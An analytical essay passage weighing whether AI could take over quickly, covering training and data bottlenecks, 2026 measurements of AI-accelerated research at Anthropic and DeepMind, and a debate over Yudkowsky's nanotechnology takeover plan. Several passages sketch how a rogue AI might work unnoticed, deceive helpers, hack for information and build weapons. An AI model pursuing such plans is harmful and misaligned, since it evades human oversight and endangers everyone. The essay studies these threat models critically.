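After experiments identify a better design, the developer still has to train it. If each training run from scratch takes about three months, six generations in sequence would take a year and a half, even if the research between them took no time. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, treat training time as a separate bottleneck but conclude that developers could work around it.

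A developer can reduce delays from training by adjusting an existing model instead of training one from scratch, or by improving its scaffolding, which takes no training. The developer can also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. Suppose every generation makes training ten times more efficient, and the developer uses a factor of about 3.2 to shorten the next run and the remaining factor of 3.2 to make a more capable model. The runs would then last 91, 29, 9 and 3 days, and so on, and even an endless series of them would take less than four and a half months in total.

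However, the tenfold gains would have to arrive just as quickly. Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins with a doubling every eleven days, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes about five weeks. From the second run onwards, the developer would wait longer for the research than for the training. The runs also take chips away from the AI researchers and their experiments, so giving half the chips to the first run would leave half as many for everything else during those three months.

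An explosion lasting days or weeks would therefore have to consist almost entirely of changes to models that already existed.

### Whether data would run short

AI models learn from examples, and critics doubt that anybody could produce the right ones fast enough. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, makes this case in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published by the AI news site Transformer. He argues that AI research involves many skills that people learn by doing, such as running enormous clusters of chips, coordinating dozens of projects and sensing which ideas are promising. Much of this knowledge has never been written down, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has carried out. Even a model that learned more efficiently from each example would lack examples of these skills.

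Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds simulated tasks that leading AI companies use to train their models. McIntyre reports a shortage of experts. For example, tasks that train a model to resist malicious instructions have to come from people who are very good at attacking models, and there are few of them. He warns that rushing the work produces "slop".

Davidson responds in Forethought's piece on data by considering quantity, quality and coverage separately. He doesn't expect a serious shortage in quantity, because better software means reaching the same ability with less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments.

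Data quality is more of a problem. Developers have so far improved their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts for good demonstrations, which brings it closer to the best human work. To go beyond that level, AI has to make better examples than any that exist. It can do this by thinking for a long time about each one, or by setting itself problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, but both methods take more computation than copying an expert.

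AI research would keep producing methods that the training data doesn't cover. Present models understand the transformer because of millions of articles, tutorials and programs that use it, and a newly invented replacement would have none of these. Models might therefore match people at today's methods but fall behind them again on methods the models had invented themselves. Davidson calls the effort needed to make up for this a "paradigm tax". AI could write the missing tutorials, though present models learn less from AI-written material than from human writing.

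Davidson argues that these limits would delay an explosion without stopping it. If each step was going to be shorter than the one before, it still will be when every step takes 50% longer. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time. His reasoning is correct if the slowdown factor stays constant. But in Forethought's simulation with r at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 97% as long as the last, so a slowdown factor that grew by 3 or 4% with each doubling would cancel the acceleration. This could plausibly happen if good examples become gradually harder to obtain as AI moves further from anything people have done. Davidson also accepts that better data may account for a large part of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress. If so, and if data become harder to improve above the human level, forecasts based on that record are too optimistic.

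Critics and defenders differ even more over skills outside AI research. Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Davidson replies that an intelligence explosion would first produce a learning method as efficient as a person's, and that learning methods transfer between fields much better than trained models do. A program trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method of teaching itself worked for both games. A thousand people in each job could then record their screens and wear cameras, giving AI more than 300 years of experience to learn from within four months. Reed expects a similar scheme at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, to need months of recording, fail on the first attempt and take years.

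A company with willing customers might settle that argument by experiment, but a rogue AI could hardly recruit thousands of people to wear cameras without explaining what the recordings were for. It would need a plan that relied on skills it could practise on computers, such as hacking, or that people have already documented in great detail.

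## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

AI has been helping with AI research for long enough that any change of pace should show up in AI companies' records. In autumn 2026, METR looked for such a change at Anthropic and found that progress was about twice as fast as before. Google DeepMind checked its own records and found no significant change.

### METR at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents, and they held about fifteen interviews. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

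The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing on this and other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

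Anthropic had published its own estimate of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could still be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace. Much of the evidence for a lasting acceleration therefore comes from models that outsiders cannot test.

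METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute could still have kept growing at its old rate, so this does not mean that Anthropic made its progress on a fixed stock of chips. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it considers this number very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

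If Anthropic's research pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times the old pace without the extra help from AI. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. This fits reasonably well with Anthropic's statement in August, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. But METR, which also read a private version of Anthropic's August report, said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL, a Utah news outlet.

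Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI sped them up mainly as an assistant. METR's understanding was that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the central parts of training. But the researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this might soon change.

METR says its estimate could be too high or too low. In the opening of its report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR warns that AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

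### The missing bottlenecks

METR also looked for the shortages that critics of a fast takeover predict, and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence so far against the view that such limits are about to stop the acceleration, but it is also the finding METR trusts least. METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes it as "not confident in our current assessment".

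Even if METR is right, research could still hit a ceiling at higher speeds, because a shortage of experiments might not be noticeable at only twice the old pace. Twelve months is also a short horizon for judging whether software could improve a thousandfold, though it is much longer than the weeks a fast takeover is supposed to take.

Outsiders cannot check any of this properly. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything non-public, took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed parts included the analysis of bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company removed the details because they were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap". He accepted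 that this made METR's work harder to check and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to models and free use of them. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. That makes wishful thinking less likely, but METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the data, and outsiders can't see what they disagreed about.

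### Google DeepMind's opposite finding

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported on its own research in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new leading model. One heading reads "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", where "end-to-end" means over the whole process, from the idea to the finished model.

*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that DeepMind surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and tracked an internal index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points per month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points per month afterwards, but the difference is not statistically significant.

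But 0.118 divided by 0.091 is about 1.3, the lower of the two figures METR said would not surprise it. DeepMind had only about half a year of data from after April, too little to distinguish a 30% acceleration from none. Its result is evidence against a large speed-up at DeepMind, but little evidence either way about a small one. The two companies also used different indexes and starting dates, so part of the gap between 1.3 and 1.9 may come from these differences in measurement.

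Argon scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed this to greater investment and more compute rather than to help from AI. METR had to make the same kind of attribution at Anthropic and reached the opposite conclusion. Both attributions depend on information that only insiders have.

DeepMind reports that AI writes over 75% of its production code. The share of code changes its staff hand over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, so about 88% still needed human work. People also choose research directions, design experiments and diagnose training failures. Argon solved only about half the tasks in one of DeepMind's internal tests.

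Google's leaders have sounded more enthusiastic about AI's contribution to AI research than the company did in its October safety report, which, unlike their remarks, included numbers. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, said around the time of Argon's release that Gemini models were already helping to make their successors and that Google was starting on the path of recursive self-improvement. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. That is hard to reconcile with the October report unless something changed in the intervening weeks or Kavukcuoglu was using the phrase loosely, to include any help from AI. A company also has reasons to describe the same facts differently to customers and to people assessing its risks.

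### Why staff report much larger gains

In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had estimated about half that. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

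The two figures can both be true. Suppose staff do their own work 12 times faster, but training runs and experiments take as long as before. By Amdahl's law, the whole process is 1.7 times faster if staff work used to take about 44% of the time. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real share, but 44% is plausible.

People may also use the time AI saves them for work of little value. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked separately about speed, meaning how much less time tasks take, and value, meaning how much the results are worth to the person, the team or its leaders. Speed can increase more than value because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that nobody would otherwise have done. An engineer who makes twenty charts in an hour instead of one is twenty times faster at making charts, but may have needed only one chart.

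Staff may also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report criticised the company's employee survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to METR's earlier research on how badly people answer such questions. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but there is less reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed.

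In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written after Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain, a member of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considers what the claim would mean if taken literally. AI assistance would have to be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The author thought this very unlikely, but would have expected powerful AI much sooner if persuaded of it.

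Records of code are a poor measure of how much AI has sped up research, though they seem more objective than polls. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, or accepted into its shared software, as of May 2026, and that the amount of merged code had risen about eightfold. But research does not speed up in proportion to the amount of code. A high share of AI-written code doesn't necessarily mean faster research either, since DeepMind had a similar share and found no significant acceleration.

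Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, nevertheless argues that the eightfold rise implies a large gain for each researcher. If coding became instantaneous, a researcher who had spent half the time coding and half on everything else, and whose work needs the two in fixed proportions, could finish twice as much research and would need only twice as much code. People at Anthropic are writing eight times as much, so either the extra code is useful or they are wasting effort. Kwa concludes that researchers have plausibly become more than twice as productive. The July note on METR's website gives a range of 2.33 to 2.66 for one version of the calculation, in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

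The same note lists ways this could be wrong. AI may write twice as many lines to do the same job, the extra code may be worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code, or researchers may be producing it because they enjoy it. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. A commenter adds that easier coding lets a team test more ideas, but that good ideas turn up about as often as before. Even if Kwa is right, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive still have to wait for their experiments, so the company's overall gain could be much smaller. Anthropic had put its own overall gain at the time of Mythos "well short of" 2x.

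### AI 2027 and its revisions

Several people compared METR's result with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress at a fictional leading company 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, about twice as fast by the end of that year and 3 times as fast in January 2027. The multiplier reaches 4 in March 2027, when the company has an enormous workforce of superhuman coders, and 50 in September 2027, when its AI researchers are better than any human.

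Mowshowitz considers Anthropic several months ahead of this timetable. The two measures are not quite comparable, because the scenario counts only progress in algorithms, while AECI also reflects growth in compute. Davidson and Houlden attributed about half of recent progress to each. If compute's contribution has continued at its old rate, a doubling of the overall pace means that software is improving 3 times as fast as before. It would be improving 1.4 times as fast without AI's share of the acceleration. On this estimate, AI has multiplied the pace of software progress by 3/1.4, or about 2.1, which puts Anthropic about on schedule, and perhaps a couple of months early. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speedup would put AI's multiplier between 1.4 and 2.8.

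In December 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues had published a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later than their previous timetable, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less beforehand. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had forecast that AI would speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's finding bears directly on these expectations. After it appeared, Kokotajlo returned to a baseline in which the intelligence explosion happens in 2027, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194*. Mowshowitz thinks some people have now changed their minds too much.

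If a forecast speed-up of 2 comes true, that is some reason to take the same forecaster's figure of 4 seriously. It is weak support for the figure of 50, which depends on AI researchers better than any human and enough experiment compute to keep them busy, neither of which anyone has observed yet. A speed-up that later levelled off at 5 would have looked the same in October 2026.

### Naam's objection

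Ramez Naam, a writer and technology investor, argued in a September 2026 essay that the loop in which AI improves AI is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, a chain reaction sustains itself only if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is at least 1. Naam's estimate would correspond to a k of 0.1 to 0.2. Each improvement made by people or bought with new chips would lead to further improvements only a tenth to a fifth as large, which would lead to still smaller ones. The total would be 1/(1 − k) times the original improvement, so AI would multiply the pace of progress by only 1.11 to 1.25.

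METR's central figures imply a multiplier of about 1.7, or a k of 0.4, which is a stronger loop than Naam's but still well below 1. The bottom of METR's range gives a k of 0.18, which is consistent with his estimate. Naam wrote in September, before METR released results that included Anthropic's newest internal models, which outsiders had no way to count at the time.

The formula that converts a speed-up into k assumes that all the further improvements have already arrived, and it gives a k below 1 for any finite speed-up. But a loop that had recently become strong enough to sustain itself would also show a modest speed-up at first, which makes it hard to judge the loop from its results so far. The value of k may also change over time, and in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration the loop was getting stronger. So Naam's argument is better as a description of 2026 than as a forecast for 2028.

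### From twice as fast to a takeover in months

At twice its old pace, AI research makes three years' worth of progress in a year and a half. Making the same progress in a month would require a 36-fold speedup, and making it in a week would require a 156-fold speedup, both far beyond any measured so far.

The pace may keep rising, however, and then the time depends on how quickly it does. The table starts from twice the old pace.

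| How the pace changes | Time for 3 years' worth of progress | Time for 10 years' worth |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at twice the old pace | 18 months | 5 years |
| Doubles every year | 12 months | 26 months |
| Doubles every six months | 10 months | 18 months |
| Doubles every three months | 7 months | 12 months |

By the end of the year in the last row, research is going about 30 times as fast as it used to. METR's measurement does not show which row is right, because 1.9 is a single average for the whole period since October 2025. Staff's estimates of their own productivity doubled within a few months, but METR trusted these figures least.

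After METR's report, the researcher Paul Christiano said there was a material risk of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. If a takeover required ten more years' worth of progress, the pace would have to rise at least as fast as in the last row for it to happen in that time. A takeover that required only three years' worth, or that relied on abilities AI already has, could come sooner without such a rise. Christiano's warning is therefore partly about how much more capable AI would have to be, which can't be determined by measuring research speed.

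The time it takes for one generation of AI to help build the next also matters. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls this the generation time and argues that economists' models have neglected it. He finds that growth towards an infinite value at a fixed date is harder to achieve than those models suggest, although growth can still be faster than exponential without it. Anthropic's recent models give a rough idea of the current generation time. Three unreleased models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. If each helped to make the next, a generation took roughly five or six weeks, so a takeover lasting a few days would have to happen within a single generation.

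A company with thousands of staff and some of the world's largest data centres achieved this twofold speed-up, with people still directing the work. A rogue AI would have to do its research on whatever chips it could use without anyone noticing. Outsiders' limited view of AI research might help it somewhat, since the acceleration METR reported had begun about a year before the report came out.

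## Calculation in place of experiment

Fast scenarios often include an invention, such as a weapon or a new way of manufacturing, that works the first time anyone builds it. Physical inventions normally need repeated rounds of design, testing and correction. A system that could calculate the result of every test could complete these rounds by calculation and build only the final version. Critics doubt that any system would have enough computing power or knowledge to make such predictions.

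### An alien message and a plan

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the standard statement of the view that thought can replace most experiments. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to change brightness, one every second, and people realise that the changes encode a picture. The first picture takes about seven weeks to arrive, and the second comes ten years later. From a handful of pictures, physicists work out much of the physics of the senders' universe and conclude that their own universe is a simulation on the senders' computer. The senders are slow and not very bright. People talk them into granting internet access, break into their computers, order some parts from their laboratories and pay someone in the senders' world to assemble them. The parts form tiny machines, which build better machines, and the senders never suspect anything.

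The moral of Yudkowsky's story is that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information in his data. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. General relativity would be one hypothesis, perhaps not the leading one, and the superintelligence would not yet know whether it was true. The physicists in the story also need more data to choose between hypotheses. After ten years of argument, they still have two theories of the first picture. The second picture rules one out, and the third forces a major revision of the other.

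The story also assumes far more computing power than exists today. To explain how much the pictures could reveal in theory, Yudkowsky imagines a computer of infinite power that simulates every possible universe. In the final part, people think for half a billion years while three days pass for the senders, so they think about 60 billion times faster. On the earlier estimates, the fastest copy of a present model thinks perhaps seventy times faster than a person. About nine people in the story are working at any one time, so together they do some 4.5 billion years of work in the three days. The data centre at Abilene could do about 72,000 years of human work in the same time, on the earlier estimates. Yudkowsky wanted to show how far the theoretical limit lies above human performance, and was willing to bet that nobody, not even a superintelligence, would come close to it.

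In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky presented a plan much like the story's ending as his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. He calls it a lower bound because he expects a real superintelligence to think of something better. In the plan, the AI gets access to the internet, has commercial firms make parts to its designs, and bribes or persuades someone who does not know they are dealing with an AI to combine them. This produces a microscopic factory that builds more capable machines, which spread around the world unnoticed and strike everyone at the same moment. The plan is fast because the first factory and everything it builds work without any trial and error.

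### The cost of the calculation

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal replied to this plan in 2023. The physicist agrees that an AI with internet access can look up the laws of physics rather than deduce them from a webcam. But titotal argues that using those laws to predict what a real object will do takes computing time, and for many questions an impossible amount.

The electrons in a crystal are a good example. In principle, Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, describes them completely. But electrons repel one another, so nobody can work out where one is likely to be without considering all the others. Suppose a physicist divides space into a grid with K points along each of its three dimensions, which gives K^3 places. One electron then needs K^3 numbers, one for each place it might be. Two electrons need K^3 × K^3, because the description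 has to cover every position of the first combined with every position of the second. For N electrons,

numbers needed = K^(3N)

Table salt contains one chlorine atom for every sodium atom, and such a pair has 28 electrons. Even on a coarse grid with K = 10, describing them exactly takes 10^84 numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is only to store the description, before any calculation starts. Better hardware hardly helps, because each additional electron multiplies the total by a thousand. A computer with a million times as much memory could handle two more electrons.

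Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular is density functional theory, or DFT, which replaces the joint description of all the electrons with their overall density at each point in space. This makes the problem manageable, but the physicist has to approximate how the electrons affect one another. The simplest version, LDA, treats them as part of a uniform soup. Computing time grows as N^3 for LDA and as N^4 for a more accurate method called GW. In titotal's illustration, a 128-core supercomputer takes one minute to apply LDA to 100 electrons, roughly a crystal with ten atoms in its repeating unit. The other times are calculated from the two powers, assuming for simplicity that the methods differ in nothing else.

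| Electrons | LDA (cost grows as N^3) | GW (cost grows as N^4) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A large data centre could greatly shorten these times. Suppose that each of Abilene's 400,000 chips did this work ten times as fast as titotal's supercomputer, which is a guess, and that the work could be divided perfectly among them. The 19,000-year calculation would then take less than two days. But that is one prediction about one arrangement of roughly a thousand atoms, and the site could not run any AI researchers in the meantime. The table also shows that the number of electrons each method can handle grows much more slowly than the computing power used. With a million times as much computing, LDA can handle a hundred times as many electrons in the same time, and GW only about thirty times as many.

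The approximations also lose accuracy. titotal's example is the band gap, a range of energies that the electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. LDA band gaps are often off by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison, the full version of GW was much more accurate but still off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. titotal concludes that no current method is guaranteed to calculate the band gap of an unfamiliar material to within 1% in any practical time, and that many other properties are harder to calculate.

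One reply is that a superhuman physicist would find better approximations, but titotal asks how anybody could know this. There must be some limit to the accuracy that a given amount of calculation can achieve, however clever the method, but nobody knows where that limit lies for most problems. Any claim about whether a superhuman system would find a good enough shortcut is therefore a guess.

Several readers objected that hard problems often have easy cases. Computer scientists describe how the computation needed to solve a whole class of problems grows with their size, but an AI has to solve only the cases its plan depends on. It could also choose designs whose behaviour is easy to predict, such as parts so large and rigid that quantum effects hardly matter. And a plan only has to be good enough, just as a grandmaster can win without playing perfectly. Finding the shortest route through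 many cities is hard, for example, but a fast method always finds a route no more than 50% longer than the shortest.

### Facts that nobody has written down

Even a perfect solution to Schrödinger's equation would not give the band gap of a particular piece of silicon, because the band gap depends on the silicon's temperature, pressure and impurities, and on whether its atoms form a regular crystal. However fast the system calculates, somebody has to measure these things or at least tell the system about them.

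People are even harder to predict. titotal imagines an AI that talks with a man for a week and then tries to guess his password, which is the name of his first cat. His parents adopted the cat, already named, from somebody they met once. Nothing the man says is connected to how that stranger names cats, so no analysis of his words can reveal the name. *That Alien Message* accepts the principle that data contain no information about a quantity uncorrelated with them.

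The head of a company trying to build molecular machines made the same point in a discussion of titotal's argument. Another participant had imagined 10,000 of the best engineers and scientists with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but almost no experiments and limited computing power. He guessed they might have a 40% chance of designing working nanotechnology. The head of the company replied that the same team could spend its billion years trying to work out how many fingers someone was holding up behind their back and would still be guessing.

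The participant also argued that such a team, given the books of 1900, could probably have designed a working aeroplane at the first attempt by making everything stronger than necessary. That is plausible for aeroplanes. A safety margin takes care of not knowing exactly how strong a wing has to be. It is less help if the designer does not know whether the parts will form at all. The head of the company added that everybody now knows aeroplanes are possible, while nobody knows whether there is a practical route from present tools to molecular machines. (He does think there is one, since his company is looking for it, but he expects it to take years of laboratory work whether a person or a machine is in charge.)

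A clever system can often get a missing fact without running its own experiment. It could steal the password through a software flaw instead of guessing it, read unpublished laboratory records, or write to researchers to interest them in making the measurement it needs. These methods work well when somebody already has the fact or could easily find it. But the head of the company says that no laboratory is equipped to make the measurements that matter most for molecular machines, and that preparing one would take years.

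### Errors that build up

Prediction is also harder when each step depends on the last. A simulation of moving atoms calculates where they will be a moment later, then starts from those positions to calculate the next step. If it calculates the forces from quantum mechanics, each step can't be much longer than a femtosecond, or 10^-15 seconds. A protein takes on the order of a millisecond to fold, which is 10^12 steps. At a minute per step, the simulation would take 1.9 million years. More chips could make each step faster, but they couldn't run the steps at the same time. Longer steps would save time but increase the errors, and in some systems small errors grow until the prediction is worthless.

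Similarly, if a plan depends on ten untested inventions and each has a 90% chance of working the first time, the whole plan has a 35% chance. A careful planner would prepare alternatives. With three designs for each invention, and independent chances of failure, each invention would have a 99.9% chance of working and the whole plan would have a 99% chance.

This answer assumes that the three designs are independent. If a system uses the same approximation to choose all three, and the approximation leaves out a force that matters, all three will probably fail together. Testing the first design would reveal the mistake, but the system was trying to avoid testing. The head of the nanotechnology company describes similar mistakes in his own field, where fast simulations gave very precise predictions for some proposed reactions that then did not go as predicted in the laboratory. The fast methods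 leave out effects that are important at that scale, and the methods that include them are too slow for anything large.

### One bad plan and all the others

titotal went through Yudkowsky's plan in five parts and guessed whether an AI could calculate each one well enough to succeed within the first few tries, with almost no experiments.

| Part of the plan | titotal's guess |
|---|---|
| Persuading people to help without alerting them | easy, apart from a small unavoidable risk that somebody notices |
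| Designing the first microscopic factory | unlikely |
| Using it to build a better one | not without mistakes, but mistakes here would do little harm |
| Designing a weapon that works on everybody | probably impossible |
| Spreading it around the world so that it strikes at once | probably impossible |

The second part depends on several uncertain predictions, because the factory has to form correctly and respond to outside signals. titotal estimated a greater than 99% chance that at least one part is beyond practical calculation, but stressed that the entries were guesses and that biology was outside titotal's expertise.

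The last two entries are the weakest part of the case. They assume that the weapon has to kill everyone at once, with no rehearsal. Yudkowsky described the plan that way, but a system could take control without killing everyone at once. Readers also pointed out that anyone who already had working molecular machines could do enormous harm by much cruder means, without an exact model of the human body. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first factory. On that point, the head of the nanotechnology company, who knows the field and wants the technology to succeed, agrees with titotal.

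Readers also objected that the failure of one plan is little evidence about the rest, since a system cleverer than people would step outside whatever restrictions they had reasoned about. Security researchers have often proved a code unbreakable, only for somebody to work out the secret from the time the computer takes to run it. titotal replied with a deliberately silly claim, that a newly started AI could kill everybody within a minute with a burst of gamma rays. If somebody shows that this is impossible, its defender can still say that the AI would think of something else. An argument that can be defended this way against every refutation gives no reason to believe its conclusion. Yudkowsky had thought about the subject for two decades before offering this plan, so titotal takes its failure as some evidence about the others.

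Counting possible plans can't settle this argument for either side. titotal accepts that other routes to world domination may be feasible and doubts that a real AI would choose Yudkowsky's. But the objection matters for speed. The plan would take days or weeks if an AI could calculate everything, but an AI that needs experiments has to acquire equipment, hire people, wait for results and start again after failures, and somebody could notice any of those experiments. Plans that use existing weapons or ordinary hacking avoid this problem because they need no new physics, but for the same reason they don't support a timetable based on miraculous inventions.

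### AlphaFold and learned approximations

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence against such arguments is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. He writes that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without a planet-sized supercomputer. He heard the question less often after AlphaFold 2 appeared in 2020.

A protein is a chain of smaller units, and in principle the order of the units determines the shape into which the chain folds. AlphaFold succeeded by learning from proteins whose shapes people had already measured. It predicts the final shape of a new protein directly from its sequence, without following the atoms through a trillion steps. With enough examples, a problem that looks hopeless if one starts from the equations can be manageable. This is a strong reply to anyone who argues that a useful prediction is impossible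 because the exact calculation takes too much computation.

AlphaFold is weaker evidence that thought can replace experiment, because it depended on earlier experiments. A public database holds hundreds of thousands of protein structures that researchers worked out in laboratories, and Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* notes that AlphaFold's strength comes from a specialised collection of data that took decades to build. Evolution had also selected the proteins in the database for folding reliably, so AlphaFold may do worse on sequences unlike anything in nature. No comparable collection exists for machines that nobody has built.

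One answer is to generate the training examples by calculation. In 2025 Meta released the results of more than 100 million DFT calculations on molecules, so that researchers could train models to imitate DFT with a tiny fraction of the computation. Such a model copies the errors of the method it learned from. To get around this, Microsoft researchers that same year used much more accurate calculations on small molecules to train a neural network to supply the approximate part of DFT. They reached the accuracy that chemists usually want for such molecules, with about as much computation as ordinary DFT. In 2023 titotal had expected machine learning to bring mostly speed and only possibly better accuracy, which now looks too pessimistic. It is still uncertain how far the gain extends beyond the kinds of molecule in the training data. Some learned models do surprisingly well on materials they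 weren't trained on, but without measurements nobody can tell whether a particular prediction is accurate.

Nvidia has reported an AI tool that cuts a three-hour circuit calculation to three seconds with 94% accuracy. The tool is excellent for trying out ideas, but an engineer about to order a circuit board that will take weeks or months to arrive would still want to run the three-hour calculation first.

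Protein design shows how much time the combination can save. A binder is a small protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target, as many medicines do, and designing one from scratch has usually taken specialists months. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two of Anthropic's models designed binders by themselves with existing open-source tools. In one mode, the models had up to 12,500 hours of H100 time over a 48-hour session, equivalent to about 260 chips running continuously. Their instructions, which eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* puts at roughly 16,000 words, also gave them a good deal of human knowledge to work from. The laboratory company Adaptyv Bio judges from the case that Claude is at least as good as an expert at operating protein design tools, though that is still some way from curing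 diseases. The design work took two days instead of months, but someone still had to make the proteins and test which ones worked.

### Robotic laboratories

If experiments are unavoidable, a system might still run them without people. *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (Singh, Lane and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory in which AI models propose changes to an enzyme and robots make and test the new versions, with no human judgement along the way. The user supplies only the starting sequence and a way to measure how good each version is.

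Robots of this sort remove the delays that occur when people sleep, make mistakes or are busy with other work. They can also test many versions at once. They do not make enzymes react or cells grow any faster, and someone must first build the laboratory for that kind of experiment. Unusual experiments that nobody planned for are much harder to automate. Scripps News quotes Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, who thinks robots are not close to handling the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. This may change, as Anthropic is investing in ways for AI agents to operate physical devices safely. A routine series of tests is already a much smaller obstacle than it was.

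### An enzyme system found in a day

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, announced the first result from a biology group the company had formed in the spring. The group was interested in reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists have made important tools from oddities they noticed in microbial DNA. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, for example, started with an unusual pattern of repeats. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains why such discoveries are hard to speed up with ordinary software. A program finds only the features its author programmed it to find. A human expert can notice something unexpected, but can't read billions of sequences.

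*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how agents running on Claude Mythos 5 searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens. One agent carried out each task and another reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They found about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases and filed 19 reports for people to read. An agent made the discovery while on a side track, when it read the raw DNA beside an odd-looking enzyme and noticed a pattern of repeats "by eye". The enzyme belongs to viruses that infect bacteria, and Anthropic calls the system ART.

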